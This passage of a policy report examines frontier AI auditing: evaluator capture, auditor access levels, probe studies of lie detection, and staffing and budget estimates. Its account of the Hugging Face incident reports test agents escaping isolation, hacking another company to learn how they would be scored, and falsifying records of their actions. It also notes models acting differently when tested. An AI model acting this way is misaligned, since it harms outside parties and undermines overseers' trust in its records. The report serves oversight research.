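Departures also deprive an overseer of experienced staff, even if nobody has been lenient. About 88% of people who started work at a banking regulator in 1988 spent at least three years in regulation. Among those who started two decades later, 64% did, and the best-educated staff tended to leave soonest. AI audit organisations may find it even harder to keep people.

### Whether AI evaluators are already compromised

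Most of the routes to capture exist in frontier AI. People who can evaluate the most capable models have often worked for a developer or could easily get a job at one. METR's chief executive and the UK AI Security Institute's chief scientist both used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Evaluators still depend largely on access that developers grant voluntarily. Developers also write the safety frameworks that a compliance review would judge them against, and they work on technical standards through the Frontier Model Forum.

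Some campaigners for stricter AI regulation conclude that the evaluation organisations do more harm than good, partly because they doubt the organisations' independence. An organisation that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, and one critic reports that insiders said they could not publicly oppose the developers without losing access. Staff on both sides also share friends, former colleagues and career prospects. An evaluator may therefore worry about the same dangers as the developer and overlook the same ones, or hesitate to reach a conclusion that friends who work there would find unreasonable.

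Their other main argument is that developers should have to show that their work is safe before they continue, because leading experts have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Under the current form of outside evaluation, a developer may go ahead unless somebody demonstrates a danger. Evaluators also cannot establish that a model is safe, and the UK institute says that it does not aim to label any system as safe. The critics add that evaluation is useful only if the law requires action on bad results, and that it has drawn money and talent away from campaigns for such a law.

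Defenders reply that lawmakers find it easier to require evaluations once organisations exist to carry them out. The United States did not require proof that a drug was both safe and effective until 1962, after decades of weaker regulation had made this stricter rule easier to adopt. They also point to existing rules, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which provides for external evaluation of the most serious risks. On shared backgrounds, they argue that expertise is scarce in every complex industry, and they would rather judge evaluators by what they publish than by where they used to work.

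The burden-of-proof argument is convincing against purely voluntary evaluation, but not against auditing in general. A law could forbid a developer to release a model until an independent auditor had accepted its evidence that the model was safe. The burden of proof would then fall on the developer, and the same evaluators could check the evidence. California's new laws weaken the claim that evaluators are distracting people from legislation, although setting standards for auditors gives them much less power than letting them block a release would.

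The argument about independence is harder to answer. METR depends on developers for access, yet it has criticised Anthropic's risk report. But an auditor could criticise a developer's methods in detail and still share its assumption that the work should continue. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, critics would have to show that developers deliberately shifted the evaluators' conclusions away from the public interest, and the overlap in staff and friendships does not show this. The overlap does give governments good reason to want some auditors from outside this circle, even if they take longer to train.

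### Supervisors who work inside the company

Overseers who work inside a company see things that a visitor would miss. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American bank groups. These teams read internal reports, meet regularly with managers and can ask them how they became comfortable with a decision. The teams get to know one company well enough to notice when something changes.

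Leicht, who writes on AI policy, wants the US government to secure similar access to AI developers for private evaluators, who would read internal messages and logs, question executives and alert officials to urgent risks. He argues that many dangerous decisions concern how a company sets up its training, and that tests of a finished model come too late to influence them. He favors private evaluators over government officials because he thinks the government currently lacks the expertise, the evaluators already have a good relationship with the developers' safety teams, and placing officials inside private companies would be too intrusive.

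That good relationship also makes capture more likely. Permanent supervisors depend on daily cooperation and have wide discretion over what to pursue, and because of confidentiality, outsiders rarely learn what they let pass. Leicht acknowledges this danger but considers it much greater while developers can choose whether to have evaluators at all. A legal mandate should make evaluators less dependent on developers for access, and so freer to annoy them, but it wouldn't stop evaluators from gradually adopting the views of the people they work with. Leicht calls this an open problem.

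Banking and nuclear regulators have tried several remedies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. Peter Wills, who has proposed this kind of supervision for AI, recommends moving supervisors at least every five years. He also suggests doing more of the work off-site, examining the same issue at several companies at once, and appointing someone to argue against the team's conclusions.

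Rotation has the best evidence, but that evidence comes from ordinary inspections, not permanent supervision. Jin and Lee found that new restaurant inspectors noticed problems their predecessors had missed, and Short and colleagues found that factory auditors recorded fewer violations when a team member had audited the factory before. But rotated auditors have to learn each new company. If that takes six months of a three-year placement, the organisation needs about 20% more people than if everyone already knew the company. With five-year placements, it needs about 11% more. Rotation between developers also doesn't stop auditors from adopting a belief that all the developers share.

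Outside review can reveal capture without ending it. Three years after Beim's report, Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, found that the bank had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. She secretly recorded colleagues pressing her to soften that finding. The New York Fed fired her but denied that the finding was the reason. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office concluded that another federal bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, could do more to address the risk of capture.

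Cooling-off periods, which restrict what officials may do for a while after they leave, are less promising in their weaker forms. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, joined a law firm, he could not appear before the SEC for its clients for a year, but POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* notes that he could still advise them behind the scenes. Sheila Bair, a former head of the US agency that insures bank deposits, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. A ban that strict would remove most of the temptation, but deHaan and colleagues warn that closing the revolving door would probably either force the SEC to pay more or make it harder to attract the best lawyers. The effect on recruitment could be severe for AI auditors, whose alternative employers are often the developers.

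Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these remedies reduces capture among permanent supervisors, and Moss and Carpenter say research on prevention is at an early stage. A sensible precaution would be to have the team inside the company collect the evidence and have people who have never worked there interpret it. Close supervision doesn't always require permanent on-site staff. British bank regulators, for example, tend not to station any at the banks they supervise.

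### Whether audits protect large developers from smaller rivals

Stigler originally worried that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. Large AI developers may similarly support mandatory audits because smaller rivals could not afford them. A $5 million audit is 0.05% of a $10 billion research budget, but 5% of a $100 million one.

Rules in other industries have burdened small firms more than large ones. The economist Sam Peltzman says that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far better than small ones can, and that the banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Both sets of rules may still have been worth having. A large developer's support for audits also doesn't prove that it wants to hurt its rivals, since it might want protection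 from competitors who cut corners on safety.

The usual answer is to exempt smaller companies. One proposal would begin with the ten to twelve largest developers, roughly those that spend at least $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and exempt start-ups and universities. Small companies may also have more political influence than the suspicion implies. Stigler himself found that when the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%.

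A spending threshold works only while dangerous capabilities remain expensive to build. Smaller companies can acquire similar capabilities for much less money by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one or adapting a powerful, openly released model. The same proposal would therefore extend audits to any developer whose model demonstrates dangerous capabilities, whatever it spends. This would close a safety gap but bring back part of the burden on smaller rivals, unless the government paid for their audits or required only audits proportionate to the danger.

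## What auditors must be able to see and test

Even an honest auditor with no ties to a developer can miss a fault that the developer hides. The evidence auditors can see limits their detection rate. If a fault leaves no trace in that evidence, they can't detect it, and adding more auditors with the same evidence won't help.

### Kinds of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for auditors. Black-box access shows them only a model's answers. Gray-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and may let auditors train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives them access to all of the model's internal calculations.

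Black-box tests of a public product can be misleading even about that product. Safeguards may block a dangerous request that the model could have fulfilled, which hides the capability from auditors. Query limits may also leave auditors with too few answers for reliable statistics. Auditors need a version of the model without safeguards to learn what an attacker could do after getting around them.

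Other kinds of evidence lie outside the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to the records of a system in use, including the instructions its operator gave it and a log of every action it took. Such logs are especially important for AI agents because they show what an agent did in the past, which questioning the model now cannot show. Outside investigators usually start with inputs and outputs, and need the developer's cooperation to get anything more.

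Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see incident reports, meeting notes and records of how the developer used its computing power. The computing records could reveal a training run that nobody had mentioned. Interviews with staff can fill in what nobody wrote down. Models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, so records of their ordinary work may be better evidence than test results.

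### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can give.

| Level | What auditors can see | Duration | What they can find | What they cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
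| AAL-2, moderate | Gray-box access to key systems; safety documents, samples of logs, past incidents; staff in several departments | Months at least | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; any process, decision or relevant member of staff | Several years | Most concealment; major hidden training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
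| AAL-4, very high | Everything, with tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels differ mainly in how much auditors trust the company. At AAL-1, they largely accept what it tells them. At AAL-2, they gather most of the evidence themselves but still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy even a rival government, for instance if the United States and China agreed on safety rules and wanted to check each other's compliance.

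Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as companies that had a system within three months of the state of the art at some point in the past year. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

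The scale draws on practice in other industries and on expert judgment. Nobody has measured the detection rate at each level. Real arrangements also don't fit its levels neatly. METR's team at Anthropic has long-term access close to an employee's, as at AAL-3, but it cannot see the models' architecture and has no authority to examine whatever it likes.

AAL-2 is a sensible goal until the higher levels are ready. But audits of the leading developers, which may have the most to gain from hiding a problem, would not be designed to catch deliberate deception. So governments should not treat a clean AAL-2 report as evidence that the developer has hidden nothing.

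### Trading access for data and computing power

Developers resist giving auditors more access, so it would help to know whether auditors could make do with something else. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this with a seven-step method:

1. Choose what the auditor wants to find out, such as whether a model's reply is a lie.
2. Choose a measure of how well the auditor does.
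3. Build a "probe", a small neural network that stands in for the auditor. It takes in whatever the auditor can see and gives a verdict.
4. List the auditor's resources and the amounts of each to try.
5. Train and test the probe with every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat this with different probe designs, and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw curves that connect the combinations with equal scores.

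An auditor can substitute access for data, or data for access, if the same curve passes through a point with much access and little data and a point with little access and much data. If adding more of a resource doesn't change the score, that resource is no use for the task. This method is for laboratory research, not actual audits, because the researchers must know the right answers in advance. The scores are minimums, because a better probe might score higher with the same resources.

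Goyal and colleagues varied three resources: access, data and computing power. A neural network passes information through a series of layers, and they measured access by how many layers the probe could see, starting from the output. They measured data by the number of queries to the model, and computing power by the probe's number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They ran each combination 64 times.

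| Task | Models audited | Queries | Parameters in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Spot manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Spot lies | 4 open language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

A classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants to approve or reject. Its fairness gap is the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If it approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. When the probe was reasonably large, more queries reduced the average error in estimating the gap by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which an auditor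 can see without looking inside the model.

In the manipulation task, the auditor asks how the model treats one case, and the developer passes off the model's response to a different case as the answer. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by the chance that they would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5 however many queries they had. With access to every layer, the average rose to roughly 0.69. All the calculations that should have led to a prediction are harder to fake than the prediction itself. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

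The lie detection task used language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Seeing the layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. More training data partly made up for not seeing a layer. Probes that saw no hidden layer scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 transcripts, while probes that saw one scored 0.92 after only 100. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98.

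These probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were missing from their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where a model gives a different answer under pressure than under neutral conditions, scores for two of the language models fell to about 0.5. More access or more data sometimes made the results worse, probably because the probes learned details specific to the lies in their training data.

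#### What this means for frontier developers

The numbers don't carry over to audits of frontier developers. The small classifiers had five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters each, and learned from randomly generated data. Goyal and colleagues trained the fairness probe on 1,155 models whose gaps they already knew, and no auditor will ever have that many frontier models with known faults. The four language models were real, but in the training examples they lied because someone had told them to. The experiments also left out logs, documents, interviews and the models' training data. Goyal and colleagues say it remains open how the results would look for large models across more kinds of audit.

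The reasoning carries over better to frontier audits. A developer can reasonably offer auditors more queries instead of deeper access if the fault shows in the model's outputs, but no number of queries is enough if the developer may be tampering with those outputs. A law that set the same level of access for every audit would therefore require too much in some cases and too little in others. The failure to detect new kinds of lies matters more in frontier audits than in the laboratory, because a real deception may not resemble any example the auditor has.

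In other experiments, researchers plant a flaw in a model and see who can find it. The results confirm that detection depends on more than access. In one experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with black-box access did not. But in *AuditBench* (2026), the best black-box tools beat every white-box tool. White-box tools raised an AI investigator's success rate from 40% to 47% on one group of models and made almost no difference on another. The way researchers had trained the flaw into the model mattered more, with the average success rate across all tools ranging from 51% for the easiest group to 22% for the hardest.

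*How to train your model organism* (2026) tested whether an auditor could find biases planted in medical models. All three white-box methods helped the auditor find racial bias, but one of them made age bias harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that these results may not apply to flaws that arise in ordinary training. Auditors need time to learn which tools work on which faults, so a week of white-box access may be of little use.

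### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared an improvised message board inside Artifactory, and that around 700 joined the attack. Artifactory is another company's software, which OpenAI ran to supply agents with code packages. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test would be scored. Around 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.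 They downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. The attack ended on July 13, but OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until July 19. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate.

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its findings, and invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. Two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation.

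#### What better evidence revealed

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions that OpenAI had selected. During the first visit they received about 200 more, and late on the last day they got the full message board, with 1.2 million entries. On the second visit they picked messages at random and tried to trace them to the agents that wrote them. They found that most of the agents behind the attack were missing from their transcripts. When OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample, it found that the investigators' transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity.

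OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts that it had found with a simple search. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators could match 99 to an agent in their set. They discovered only during this third visit that agents had falsified parts of the records of their actions in at least 96 transcripts. An earlier scan for deception had missed the falsification.

The team was the same size, but it had two more days and faster access to the AI models it used for the analysis. If the investigation had ended after the first visit as planned, three honest and competent people would have published a report that missed the tampering. Their random sampling is also a useful precaution for any audit, because it tests whether the developer has handed over everything relevant instead of taking the developer's word for it.

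#### Which limits more staff would have removed

A larger team would have helped most with the reading. Wijk and colleagues left much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes took a while to notice the agents' mistakes. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the team could not rule out that it had misled them. They ran twelve scans of the full set of transcripts but didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of the scans.

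But no realistic number of people could have read all 1,300 transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words). If the average was two million, one transcript would take about 100 hours to read, and all of them would take one person 65 working years. Ten extra investigators, working ten hours a day for six days, could have read six transcripts. They would have done better to check the AI agents' most important claims against the transcripts.

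Extra staff would not have removed the other limits:

- **The main model.** The investigators could not run it, so they could not test how it would have behaved in other circumstances. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.
- **The seven questions.** These left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were good enough.
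- **Redaction.** OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. They had included more than 100 in their private report. They said that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.
- **Goodwill.** The investigators were aware that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and say this affected some of their judgment calls, though they stand by their conclusions. More colleagues who relied on the same goodwill would have felt the same pressure.

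OpenAI's own report shows that the excluded questions mattered a great deal. On May 26, six weeks before the attack began, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the hacking tests, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. On July 5 OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the software hosting the board. It made some repairs and resumed testing two days later.

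Auditors with AAL-2 access to incident records and staff might have learned of the message board in May or June. Tests of OpenAI's released products could not have revealed it. It is less certain that auditors would have understood its importance, since OpenAI's own staff didn't.

OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back twice and supplying the data that exposed gaps in the earlier drafts, but it did so voluntarily. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not even trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law, which defines a critical incident narrowly. Before the investigators published their report, METR had said that a full investigation could take weeks or months and would require complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run every model involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges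 independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* also appeared, wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have, by law if necessary.

### Why developers limit access, and possible answers

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, can be worth billions of dollars, and anyone who copies them has the model. Even black-box access has risks, because researchers have used it to extract training data and to train rival models on the model's answers. Logs may contain customers' private conversations. If several developers share an auditor, one company's secrets may reach another. Export controls may forbid a developer to show some information to foreign auditors.

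Brundage and colleagues answer that other industries already manage similar risks. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" can study the target's secrets while staying out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers, and face legal penalties for leaks. Software can also let auditors test a model without seeing it, and without the developer seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. If a developer still refused access without a good reason, auditors would assume the worst in their report, as financial auditors may do.

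Developers can share more than they usually do. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning for its pilot.

Precautions can make audits less effective, however. Wijk and colleagues wrote parts of their report after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer look up some details, such as which agent had written a particular passage. Dividing an audit among people who each see only one part protects secrets but makes it harder to notice faults that arise from how the parts interact. OpenAI's decision to encrypt the research model was understandable after what its agents had done. Because encryption preserves the model, OpenAI could later let investigators test it in a properly isolated environment.

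The risk of leaks is also a reason to give white-box access to a small team, and to have a larger number of auditors do the work that needs only queries, documents or interviews. If each person with white-box access had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious leak in a given year, five people would create a risk of about 0.5% and fifty a risk of about 5%. But the small team would be the only outsiders able to detect some of the most serious faults, so their competence and independence would matter even more.

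## How many people frontier AI auditing needs

Nobody has measured how many auditors it takes to check a frontier AI developer properly. The most detailed estimates come from Stein and colleagues (2024), who used two methods. They scaled up the number of staff that American public bodies use to oversee other industries, and they asked people who test AI models how much labour an audit takes. Both methods give estimates in the hundreds of people, but a few debatable choices could change either estimate by a factor of ten.

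### Scaling up from other industries

For each industry, Stein and colleagues estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs, each one person's full-time work for a year) the responsible public body devotes to auditing. They divided that number by the industry's revenue and multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for American revenue from advanced AI. In aviation, for example, about 1,822 FTEs oversee an industry with revenue of $63 billion, or about 29 FTEs for every $1 billion. At that rate, a $25 billion AI industry would need about 720 FTEs, which they report as a range of 600 to 900.

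| Industry | Auditing staff at the public body | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Scaled to $25 billion | Share of technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 66.7 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 28.9 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 13.6 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 6.5 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Telecoms devices | Under 30 | 0.2 | Under 30 | 20–40% |
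| Securities ratings | 30 | 0.2 | Under 30 | 0–20% |
| Accounting | Under 30 | About 0 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

They conclude that a public body in a country like the United States will need hundreds of auditing staff if the risks of AI stay high and a few firms continue to dominate. In their ranking by risk and market concentration, AI comes between aviation and power-grid cybersecurity, but they are unsure of its position. On a scale from 1 to 3, AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, compared with 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity and 1.43 for accounting.

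The table counts only public employees, so some of its numbers are misleadingly small. The accounting figure is two people at the Securities and Exchange Commission, who handle the appointments and budget of the board that oversees auditors. It leaves out the board's own staff and all the private accountants who do the audits. The aviation figure is also low, because manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work. The Federal Aviation Administration would need about 10,000 more people to take back all of that work, and including them would raise the aviation-based estimate for AI from about 720 to 4,700.

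The nuclear figure is the highest in the table and the least reliable. Stein and colleagues divided 36 FTEs by their $0.36 billion estimate of the market for cybersecurity at American nuclear plants. That would give 100 people per billion dollars and 2,500 for AI, which is more than the top of their own range. Two-thirds of the 36 FTEs also work on mock armed attacks on plants and checks that workers are fit for duty. Counting only the 12 who support the cybersecurity programme would give about 830 for AI. Dividing the 36 by the plants' electricity sales instead would give 30, if those sales came to $30 billion a year.

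Revenue is a poor guide to the amount of auditing work. Under this method, an AI industry with revenue of $100 billion would need 2,400 to 3,600 auditors on the aviation ratio and 5,000 to 8,000 on the nuclear one, four times as many as an industry with $25 billion. But a developer that sells the same model to four times as many customers doesn't have four times as many safeguards to check, and a developer with no revenue could have a dangerous model.

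Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the industry may not match the demand for audits, and they call their estimate a simplistic first attempt. When budget documents did not show how many people worked on audits, they usually divided a unit's staff evenly among its tasks. They counted agencies' existing staff without measuring whether those agencies audit well. Their estimate of "hundreds" is therefore best read as the size of agency that governments have tended to build for dangerous industries.

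### Adding up the work in an audit

For their second method, Stein and colleagues sent a worksheet to people who work on AI audits and received eleven replies. Three came from AI developers, three from regulators' testing teams, three from nonprofits and two from academics. The respondents estimated how many people each task would need, and for how long, in an audit of one new model or major update. They also estimated what the same tasks would need one to three years later if the risks proved high. They answered in the first half of 2024, so that period includes 2026.

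These later estimates add up to between about 54 and 457 person-months of work per model. The true range is probably narrower, because the tasks are unlikely to all need the least labour or all need the most. Nearly all the work comes from four kinds of model test, each of which would take 10 to 100 people for a month. In one, specialists in fields such as biology spend weeks probing the model for dangerous knowledge. In another, auditors study how people behave when they use the model, which took fewer than five people for a month in 2024. Governance and security audits each need at most about ten person-months.

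A simple example shows how such numbers turn into a headcount. Suppose six developers each release four models a year, and auditors test every model for five kinds of risk, with 12 people spending four weeks on each:

6 × 4 × 5 × 12 × 4 = 5,760 person-weeks.

If an auditor works 44 weeks a year, that is about 131 FTEs. Suppose each of the six developers also has two company-wide audits of its governance and security a year, each taking 15 people eight weeks. That adds 6 × 2 × 15 × 8 = 1,440 person-weeks, or about 33 FTEs, for a total of about 164.

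Some of these inputs have a source. Six companies signed the White House document on outside evaluation in September, while Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier developers. The five risks come from OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, which Khan analyses. They are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) and progress towards AI that improves itself. Stein and colleagues assume that gathering evidence on a single threat may take up to a dozen auditors, and their experts mostly thought in terms of a month per test.

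The number of releases and the size of the company-wide audits are guesses. DSIT, the British department responsible for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the institute has tested more than 30 models. That is about a dozen a year across all developers since the institute opened in late 2023, half as many as in the example.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

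| Input | Example | Lower value | Total FTEs | Higher value | Total FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6 | 5 | 136 | 12 | 327 |
| Releases per developer | 4 | 2 | 98 | 12 | 425 |
| Kinds of risk | 5 | 4 | 137 | 10 | 295 |
| Auditors per test | 12 | 1 | 44 | 100 | 1,124 |
| Weeks per test | 4 | 1 | 65 | 12 | 425 |

The number of auditors per test matters most because it is very uncertain. The low value, one auditor, matches METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring system in March. If every test in the example were that small, the 120 tests a year would occupy only eight people. The high value, 100 auditors, is the top of the experts' range for the largest tests. The two values are far apart mainly because they describe different kinds of work. One person can look for weaknesses in one safeguard, but can't establish what a capable biologist could learn from a model.

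The number of developers that need audits could also grow if the law changed. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July, would require ongoing outside assessments of "very large" developers, according to BillTrack50. PolicyRisk puts the thresholds at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI. The bill's next category down starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, so extending the audits to that category could bring in many more companies.

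The number of auditors needed also depends on how often they examine each model. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing system for frontier AI, modeled mainly on aircraft certification, in which a regulator would approve a model before training, monitor the training and then check the finished model. If each stage took as much work as one round of tests in the example, the total would rise from 164 to 425 FTEs.

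Auditors could save some labour by designing each test once and using it on every developer. If design takes a third of the work on each test, designing each quarter's tests once instead of six times would cut the 131 FTEs to about 95. The saving is limited because a developer that has seen a test could train its next model to pass it.

#### Busy months

Developers don't spread their releases evenly over the year, so an audit organisation with enough staff on average can still run short. Testing one model in the example takes 60 people for four weeks. Three releases in the same month would take 180 people, more than the entire staff of 164, even if nobody was working on a company-wide audit. The organisation would have to keep spare staff, borrow people or make a developer wait.

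The law would determine whether a late evaluation holds up a release. OpenAI's proposal would require the government to evaluate the most capable models before release, but would let a developer go ahead without penalty if the evaluators missed a deadline. Khan objects that this would make the requirement weakest when evaluators were busiest. A developer would benefit from releasing its model at the same time as its rivals. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission, which would make a temporary shortage of auditors less dangerous but more expensive for developers.

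An emergency can occupy an organisation's entire staff. In 1937 the US Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover a poisonous medicine that killed more than 100 people. An AI audit organisation without spare staff would have to abandon its scheduled audits to investigate an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited outside experts for emergencies. This only works if those experts aren't busy with the same emergency at another organisation.

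### The people and money available now

In a job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the UK AISI calls itself the "world's largest and best-funded team" working on the risks of advanced AI. Its website says it has more than 100 technical staff. Many of them do research as well as testing, but even if all of them only did testing, they would fall short of the 131 FTEs that the release tests take in the example.

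The American institute is much smaller. The government recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Including half of a two-year government loan, its funding this year is about $15 million, roughly a sixth of the British institute's, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

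Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If the same ratio holds for technical staff, CAISI has about 30, and the two institutes together have around 130. CAISI may have fewer by now, because the Associated Press reported in November that people had left. It also reported that CAISI had no permanent head.

The difference in size may be one reason the two institutes' results differ. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. But developers may not publish everything CAISI tells them, and the British institute also has closer ties to the rest of its government. With only two institutes to compare, we can't separate the effect of staff size from that of other factors.

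METR is the best funded of the nonprofits whose finances are public. Donors committed $71 million to it in six months, which is almost as much as the British institute spends in a year and seven times CAISI's regular budget. So METR could pay for many more auditors than it has sent to developers so far, if it could find them. Its staff can't simply be added to those of the public bodies, because some of them already work for one, the European AI Office, which buys technical advice from METR.

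#### What the proposed American money would buy

Members of Congress agree that CAISI needs more money but haven't provided it. H.R. 9363, a bill to establish the institute in law, would give it $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute will eventually need close to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the institute would need. Transformer explains that House rules also stopped the committee from going above $20 million.

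If an auditor costs $300,000 a year, including salary, office, management and security, an annual budget of $10 million pays for about 33 auditors, $20 million for 67 and $100 million for 333. The 164 auditors in the example would cost about $49 million a year. A $100 million budget could cover that and leave about $51 million for computing and research, but $20 million would pay for fewer than half of the auditors.

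However, computing could take a large part of the money. Khan argues that at $100 million a year, scarce experts and secure facilities for classified work would limit the institute more than computing power would, since testing a model takes much less computing than training one. Khan may be underestimating the cost of a thorough test. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of AI models in six days. CAISI's entire regular budget would pay for the AI models used in 25 such investigations, leaving nothing for salaries or other expenses.

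The British institute warned in a July briefing that a limited computing budget can make a model seem less capable of cyberattacks than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A government that spent all its new money on salaries rather than computing might therefore get more reports but miss the most dangerous abilities.

None of the proposed money was certain by autumn. Eleven AI bills had passed the House science committee, but none had reached the House floor, and the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in a different committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped Congress could vote on a combined bill in December.

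### Auditors who stay at the company

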